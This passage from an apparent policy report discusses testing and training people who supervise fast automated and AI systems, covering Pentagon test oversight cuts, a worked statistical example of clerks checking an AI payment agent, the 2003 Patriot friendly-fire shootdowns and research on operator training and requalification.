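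The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until methods for testing them mature. This exclusion was cautious in 2024, but it now leaves out much of the technology that matters most. For example, the manual would not cover the layer of Claude inside Maven, although it could cover Maven's image-recognition models.

The manual still appears to be in force. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which runs to April 2026, lists 5000.98, the instruction above it, but no replacement. A more recent Department of Defense instruction on testing also relies on 5000.98 and two related manuals.

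European aviation rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which are not binding until the agency adopts them. EASA's guidance treats human factors as part of what an applicant must show, alongside the reliability of the software. The agency distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that teams with one, and it divides teaming into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the AI carries out a task the person has given it. In collaboration, the two work on a shared problem and adjust their plan together, so each needs a similar picture of the situation. Collaboration is much harder to test, because a pilot and an AI can each perform well in separate trials and still have different pictures of the same approach to a runway.

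In the Pentagon, enforcing such rules is largely the job of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 after scandals over badly tested weapons. The office wrote Manual 5000.101 and must approve exceptions to it for the programmes it oversees. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. His order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), called some of the office's work redundant and said it affected the department's ability to deploy the best systems rapidly.

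GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, counts the results:

| | Before the cuts | Just after | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025) | 45 (January 2026) |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) | |

CBS News and Senator Warren's office (2026) give higher counts of the civilian staff before the cuts, at 118 and 126 respectively. By GAO's figures, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about three to almost six, then fell to about four. These averages do not account for lost expertise. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the knowledge to oversee some programmes.

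The order also ended all contractor support for the office, including support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, where Wojton and colleagues had developed measures for human-machine teams. For about two months, staff could not use the test data that the institute managed, according to a GAO audit quoted in a letter to Hegseth from members of Congress who want the cuts reversed. The members also wrote that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn which systems failed their tests.

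The manual's requirements still apply to programmes that have left the oversight list, but those programmes no longer have an independent office that reads their plans and can refuse an exception. Fast acquisition routes are a particular concern. Of roughly 110 programmes on one such route, only 15 were on the list in February 2026. The pressure for speed has also grown since the cuts. In January 2026, the department issued three memoranda setting out what Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) calls a "wartime-speed" agenda for AI.

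### A sample test for a fast system

None of these documents gives a complete method for testing people with a machine that acts faster than they do, but one is simple enough to put together. Suppose the company in the previous section, whose AI agent pays its bills, now holds each payment for five minutes so that a clerk can stop it. The company wants to know how many payments an hour one clerk can supervise.

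Testers first measure how long ordinary clerks take to reach a correct decision after a payment appears, and they look at the slowest responses as well as the average. If 59 different clerks each handle one payment within the time limit, the company can be 95% confident that at least 95% of clerks would do so (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05).

Sixty trials with only six clerks are worth much less, because a slow clerk is slow every time. The effective number of trials is roughly

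n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of trials, m is the number per clerk, and ρ is the correlation between one clerk's responses. With ten trials each and a correlation of 0.3, the 60 trials count as about 16. Sixteen successes are compatible with 17% of responses being too late. Recruiting more clerks therefore improves the test far more than giving the same clerks extra payments.

Testers mix false payments in with the real ones, such as duplicate invoices or changed bank details, and count how many the clerks stop. They also count the good payments that clerks stop, since someone who stops everything would catch every error. If clerks catch 90% of the planted errors, the margin of uncertainty is about 8 percentage points either way with 50 errors and about 4 with 200.

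The planted errors should be rare, because people look less carefully for something they hardly ever see, but this makes the test longer. If one payment in 20 is false, a test with 200 errors requires 4,000 payments, or about 33 hours of reviewing at 30 seconds each. If one in 100 is false, the test takes about 167 hours.

**Tempo.** Next, testers raise the rate of payments until clerks no longer catch enough errors. A simple queueing model predicts where that will happen. If payments arrive at random, review times vary widely (following an exponential curve) and the clerk takes payments in order, the share of reviews that finish too late is

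e^(−(1 − load) × time limit / average review time)

If the limit is five minutes and the average review takes 30 seconds, the last fraction is 10. The table assumes that a clerk catches 90% of the errors they review in time.

| Payments an hour | Load | Reviews finished too late | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 90% |
| 60 | 0.5 | 0.7% | 89% |
| 90 | 0.75 | 8% | 83% |
| 105 | 0.875 | 29% | 64% |
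| 114 | 0.95 | 61% | 35% |

The share of errors the clerk catches falls from 83% to 35% when the payment rate rises by only about a quarter. A test at 60 payments an hour would not reveal this drop, so testers have to raise the rate past the point where the clerk starts to fail. The company should choose its minimum catch rate before it sees the results. If the minimum is 80%, 90 payments an hour passes, but with little margin for a busy afternoon.

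Real clerks won't follow the model exactly, because they hurry when a queue builds up. Testers should therefore record the errors that clerks never reached separately from those they looked at but missed. More staff would fix the first problem, but the second may need a better display or a slower machine. Testers should also vary the order of the sessions, so that they don't mistake tiredness for an effect of tempo, and include a long, quiet shift, because attention can fail when almost nothing happens.

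Testers should score the agent alone, the clerks alone and the two together on the same payments. A second arrangement, such as sending the clerk only the payments the agent is unsure about, is also worth trying. The mine-clearing study suggests that changing the arrangement could matter more than using a better model.

After each change to the model, testers repeat at least part of the test, because an update can make the agent more accurate but the team worse. Suppose the old agent gets 10% of payments wrong, nearly all of them foreign invoices, which clerks have learned to check. They catch 90% of these errors, so 1% of all payments go out wrong. The new agent gets only 5% wrong, which would look like a great improvement if the agent were tested alone. But its errors are scattered and clerks catch just 30% of them, so 3.5% of all payments now go out wrong.

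### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose the company can accept a disastrous payment that nobody stops at most once in 10,000 payments. By the rule of three, it needs 30,000 supervised payments without a disaster to be 95% confident of meeting that limit. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them takes 250 hours. A test that allows for one disaster needs about 47,000 payments, or 395 hours. If the limit were one in a million, even the test that allows no disasters would take 25,000 hours, about 12 years of full-time work for one person.

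Planting errors makes the task much smaller, because a disaster requires two things to go wrong:

chance of disaster = chance that the agent makes a disastrous error × chance that the clerk misses it

Testers can measure how often the agent makes a disastrous error without involving any clerks, by running it on stored cases. If it makes none in about 3,700 runs, they can be 97.5% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. If the clerks then catch all 36 errors planted among ordinary payments, testers can be 97.5% confident that clerks miss fewer than one in ten. Together, these results give at least 95% confidence that the chance of a disaster is below one in 10,000. The clerks have to handle only the 36 planted errors and the ordinary payments around them, instead of reviewing 30,000 payments for the test.

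The saving depends on the strong assumption that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the agent's own. They may well be easier. An obvious duplicate is simple to invent, while an agent's real errors may look plausible to a person for the same reason that the agent missed them. Testers can reduce this problem by planting errors that the agent or earlier versions of it made. They cannot plant errors that nobody has imagined, so those would still require a limit on the total the agent may pay.

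### Doubtful measures, cost and delay

Some of the measures in these tests are poorly validated. Razin and Alexander found that trust questionnaires vary widely in quality, and a human readiness level rests on specialists' judgement. Response times and missed errors are easier to interpret, but a simulation can still distort them, because clerks who know they are being tested may pay more attention. The best way to validate any of these measures is to check whether systems that scored well later had fewer failures in use. Organisations must keep test results and accident records and let someone compare them for this to be possible, which is one reason the missing annual reports matter.

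The cost of testing is a stronger reason to limit it than to skip it. A company with three clerks can't recruit 59 clerks for a test, but it could plant 50 errors over a few weeks of normal work, as long as a second check stops the false payments from going out. This would show whether its clerks catch most errors or almost none. For a weapon, a few hundred hours of crew time cost little compared with the system itself.

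The argument about delay in Hegseth's order has some merit. While a useful system waits a year for a test, soldiers may have to rely on something worse. But testing early may save time later. The draft standard on human readiness cites estimates that changes cost up to 60 to 100 times as much once a design is final. Those estimates date from the 1990s and probably overstate the cost of changing software that a developer can update overnight. They are more convincing for changes to a cockpit, or to a job that an organisation has already staffed on the assumption that one person can supervise ten machines.

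Early testing of this kind is not yet normal practice. GAO reported in December 2025 that the Pentagon's policies for most of its weapons spending largely did not reflect leading practices such as involving testers early. By August 2026 the department had acted on none of the review's 13 recommendations, according to Senator Warren's office. The DASH experiments show that the military can compare crews with and without AI soon after a tool exists, so tests with people need not take years.

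The hardest problem is that models change faster than people can test them. If each update needed the 33 hours of reviewing in the example, weekly updates would keep one clerk testing almost full-time. The company could rerun the agent on stored cases after every update, which is cheap, and bring clerks back only when the number or kind of the agent's errors had changed. Planting a few errors in the clerks' normal work would catch some of the problems this misses.

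A company that cannot keep up even with that can update less often, though this may delay a security fix or an improvement. It could deploy an urgent fix at once but lower the limit on payments per hour until clerks have shown that they still catch the new version's errors.

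## Training and qualifying operators

Better training often looks like the simplest remedy when a test shows that people miss a machine's errors. The US Army has had more than 20 years to try it with the crews of Patriot, its air-defence missile system. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units fired at nine enemy ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, killing the aircraft's three crew members.

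### The Patriot shootdowns

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's radar screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The Patriot crew sent the automatic radio query that friendly aircraft answer. The Tornado did not answer because its equipment had a fault that the Tornado's crew did not know about, and the Patriot battery fired.

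The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists several causes that no operator could have fixed that night. Patriot's software defined an anti-radiation missile very broadly. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture.

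The inquiry also blamed training. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but had not concentrated on the weapons Iraq had or on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that a US investigation found no negligence, because the crew had followed existing procedures.

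Some units then put their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could not fire until someone had taken a second look. This precaution failed on 2 April. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how a ballistic missile appeared on the screens and an officer at battalion headquarters, who only wanted to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless a person stops it, and the first available launcher fired. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18.

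Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, attributes the track to radar interference. In his account, there was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker found the jet instead. According to US Central Command's report, as recounted in the AI Incident Database, two batteries mistook the jet itself for a missile within seconds of each other. If Hawley is right about the order, the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

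Sources also disagree about how long the crew in the Tornado case had. The British inquiry gives about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-systems integration work, gives less than ten seconds. They may be timing different intervals, but the difference matters for training. If a crew needs 30 seconds to cross-check a track, the British figure leaves about 30 seconds to spare, while Hawley's leaves them at least 20 seconds short. In that case, more scepticism would have helped only if the crew were willing to hold fire on a possible threat to their own lives before they could check it.

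### What the Army concluded and what it changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. But it found that crews had learned to trust software that ran largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms along with the nine real ones.

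The board wanted operators to have more control, which meant changing the software, the displays and the training. It asked for practice on scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", in a passage that Hawley quotes. The Army's inquiry had criticised training for "rote drills", in which crews qualified by completing a procedure correctly. Hawley argues that such crews become brittle in the same way as the software, doing well until something unfamiliar happens.

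The Army later accepted that Patriot can be wrong, taught crews how to query its classifications, and added incidents like those of 2003 to their training. It also increased oversight of decisions to fire. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new control called Weapon Safe, which keeps the system from firing until an operator consents.

Hawley's team and the Army's air-defence school tested the main training reform, deliberate practice, in which people repeatedly work on tasks slightly beyond their present ability and get expert feedback. They used a crew from a working unit and judged the results positive, though the article gives no figures. Units could then acquire the extra training equipment meant for deliberate practice, but the Army did little to adopt the method.

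By 2017, courses were not much longer, and soldiers still changed jobs before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. These errors are weak evidence that better training fails, because the Army had mostly not tried it.

### What training has to produce

Operators need a usable mental model of how the machine decides. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019), 29 Patriot soldiers ranked eight problems by how badly each could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, averaging 6.9 out of 8. Automation bias averaged 3.0, although investigators had blamed it for the Patriot shootdowns.

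The soldiers may have underestimated overtrust, since people who trust a machine too much rarely know that they do. The warrant officers, who are technical specialists, worried about it more than the others, but the groups were too small for a firm comparison. Overtrust is also connected to poor understanding of the software, because someone who does not know how it classifies a track cannot tell which classifications to doubt.

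In one suitable exercise, an instructor pauses a simulated battle and asks the crew to predict what the system will do if, for example, they return a launcher to ready in automatic mode. The instructor then runs the simulation with that action. A few minutes of this would have exposed the misunderstanding that Hawley describes in the F/A-18 case.

*Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff, 2024) recommends less formal training, in which soldiers work repeatedly with prototype AI in realistic exercises and learn its strengths and weaknesses as they would a colleague's. Ryseff, an analyst at the research institute RAND, prefers this to having the AI explain itself, because experiments have repeatedly found that explanations make people defer to AI more without making the team more accurate. Those experiments are good evidence against relying on explanations, but they don't show that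 practice works better. Soldiers who train with a prototype may also learn to expect behavior that the finished system no longer shows.

Operators also need to know where the machine fails, and there is some experimental evidence on how to teach this. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the aid could be wrong. Those who had seen errors later checked more of the information behind the aid's advice, though still not all of it.

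The kind of error operators see in training matters too. In *Experience of automation failures in training* (2016), Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell trained 45 people for three and a half hours with an automatic system that was either fully reliable, prone to wrong diagnoses or prone to missing faults. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Seeing the system miss faults evidently had not taught them that its diagnoses could also be wrong. The differences in trust produced by training disappeared during the test session.

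These are small laboratory studies, but they all indicate that a warning in a manual is a poor substitute for experiencing the error in training. For a Patriot crew, that training would include simulated friendly aircraft that look like missiles, as well as missiles that the radar misses. The instructor also has to tell the crew how rare such errors are in real operations. If one track in five is false during training, crews may become too slow to fire at real missiles.

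Practice in taking over is harder to arrange. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A simulator session usually covers only the minute of panic, and the crew arrives expecting it. Casner, Geven and Williams tested the effect of this expectation in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). Airline pilots in a simulator responded well to emergencies presented as in their regular training. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were slower and varied more.

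The Defense Science Board's unbriefed surprises address this problem. An instructor could let a shift run quietly for hours, then introduce a false track without warning. This uses a lot of crew time for one or two surprises, so it can supplement short drills but not replace them. Hawley adds that extreme situations, where skilled intervention matters most, are also the hardest to simulate.

Operators need to be able to do the task without the machine. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled results from 53 earlier papers. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then does worse than about 92% of people did when their training ended. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones.

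In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 747 with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Operators should therefore mainly practise the mental work that automation normally does for them. A battle manager could plan one problem a week with the software off, then compare the plan with the options the software generates.

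In the earlier example, 60 cyber officers would have to replace one AI agent. If each officer did two hours of such practice a month, the total would be 120 hours a month, or about three-quarters of a full-time job. Nobody knows whether two hours would be enough, so the organisation would have to test a few officers after several months and adjust the schedule.

Manual skill has a narrower use in the fastest tasks. Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too brief for people to control directly, so practice would not let a crew replace the software. The crew's knowledge is useful before an engagement, when they choose the mode, and afterwards, when they work out whether the software acted correctly.

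### Training the whole team

A crew that is skilled at its own console can still fail when working with other crews. The order that led to the F/A-18's loss passed between a headquarters and its batteries, and each may have understood its own part. The Army has a facility that links all the components involved in a decision to fire, so that crews can practise together. But the facility's staff told Hawley's team that crews often needed extensive remedial training before they could use it, according to Armed Forces Journal.

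The National Academies committee on human-AI teaming wanted people to train with the AI systems they would work with, but it mainly called for research into what that training should contain. The EU AI Act requires organisations to assign competent, trained supervisors and doesn't specify the content of the training either. An organisation that wants a curriculum today has to build its own from experiments like those above.

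### Humans as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses teams of soldiers and dogs as a guide to working with opaque AI. A dog is also opaque and sometimes disobeys, but its handler can often sense when it is about to misbehave. Wood attributes this to familiarity, which a person can have without knowing why the dog behaves as it does. Wood therefore argues that people who work with opaque AI in war or medicine should see themselves as handlers instead of users.

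Handlers would take part in the AI's training before anyone deploys it. They would learn what data it trains on, watch its mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether conditions were suitable for using it, and could halt a strike they thought too dangerous. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining.

Wood concedes several differences between dogs and machines:

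- Many weapons can share one AI, so a single mistake can spread across all of them. A dog's mistake stays with the dog.
- Dogs go wrong through fear or frenzy, while AI goes wrong through programming errors, bad or poisoned data, or enemy jamming. Handlers have to watch for different signs, and one error may point to a much wider fault.
- Attachment can defeat the purpose of using machines. One bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Wood suggests pairing handlers with the software, so that they can accept the loss of the vehicle it runs.
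- A dog can be sincere with its handler, and it is unclear how an AI could be.

The most useful part of the proposal is having handlers try to break the system, a more demanding version of the exercises in which trainees encounter errors. Handlers could do this even with a large commercial model whose original training they could not take part in. Wood only sketches the proposal and reports no trial of it.

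Wood's hope that handlers will develop "gut feelings" about their AI systems is less convincing for fast systems. A dog moves at a speed its handler can follow and gives visible signs of trouble. Software that produces thousands of options an hour gives a handler little to sense, and even a handler who knows it well may never have seen its rare failures. Wood also holds handlers responsible for what the AI does. That is fair if they can refuse to deploy it, but if they can intervene only after it has started, they could become what Elish calls "moral crumple zones", people blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

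### Requalifying after an update

Dubrow and Orvis (2019), in *Human-Machine Teaming*, point out that an update may alter a machine teammate without warning, so that people no longer know how to work with it. They suggest choosing people who are adaptable and agreeable, tolerate ambiguity and tend to trust others, but their paper reports no experiment. Some of this advice looks risky, because agreeable people may accept an AI's decisions without fully understanding them, a habit the Army's investigators found in Patriot crews.

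Patriot also shows that operators can need more training after a software update. In 2006 the Army tested new software meant to fix many of the problems from Iraq. Hawley reports that the test unit completed its training events without reaching its performance goals, and that friendly-fire errors were still far too common in the test. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new version required more of operators than the training standard prepared them for. Armed Forces Journal reports that the Pentagon's chief weapons tester reached a similar conclusion about a later Patriot test.

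An operator's qualification should therefore cover a named version of the machine, as a human readiness level does. Experience can even be a disadvantage after an update. In the earlier example of an agent that pays bills, the clerks had learned to check foreign invoices, but the new model made its errors elsewhere, so they needed to unlearn a habit that a new clerk would not have had.

Operators could qualify by taking a short test with planted errors. If they had to catch at least 8 of 10, someone who normally catches 90% of errors would pass about 93% of the time, but someone who normally catches only 60% would still pass 17% of the time. With 20 errors and a pass mark of 16, those pass rates would be 96% and 5%, so the longer test is much better at screening out weak operators and hardly affects good ones.

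As with retesting, a company could require full requalification only after updates that change which errors the machine makes. After smaller updates, operators could instead study a few of the new version's errors.

### When training is not enough

Training can shorten the time operators need and improve their calibration, but they can only become so fast. Suppose good training cuts the time a crew needs to check a track from 20 seconds to 12. If 15 seconds are available, the crew's margin goes from minus 5 seconds to plus 3. If only 8 are available, the trained crew is still 4 seconds too late. When even the fastest operators have a negative margin, more practice may do harm, because certifying them makes it look as though someone can stop the machine.

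Hawley writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. The same is true of a system whose crew is well trained but doesn't have enough time. Hawley has become less sure what adequate training would mean for this kind of supervision, because people are poor at staying alert for something that almost never happens.

It is still reasonable to argue that training operators sacrifices less than slowing the machine. Slowing it loses some of its benefit on every use, including the great majority of times when it is right. In missile defence, waiting may get people killed. Ryseff also warns that if people make their AI teammates perform worse, commanders will have to choose between removing human oversight and giving an advantage to less scrupulous opponents. Training could help them avoid that choice if operators have enough time and can learn to recognise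 the errors.

The cost of training is easy to underestimate. Research cited in Armed Forces Journal suggests that people need several years of full-time work to become merely competent with systems like Patriot. The 15 operators interviewed by Drzymala and colleagues had an average of 2.9 years' experience. If operators leave at about the time they become competent, the organisation keeps paying for training but seldom gets an expert.

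Training is also easy to promise and then skip. Hawley found that Patriot's developers and testers often dismissed human errors as isolated training issues to be fixed later, and that most were not fixed. A manager who chooses training over a slower machine should therefore have to time operators' responses before and after training, and keep the machine slow until enough operators respond in time.

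The Army ended up needing both design changes and training. Weapon Safe slows Patriot by requiring the crew's consent before it fires, but this offers little protection if the crew cannot tell a missile from a Tornado jet. Hawley's team was mildly surprised to find that each design change also created a need for more training, because crews had to learn new procedures to use it.
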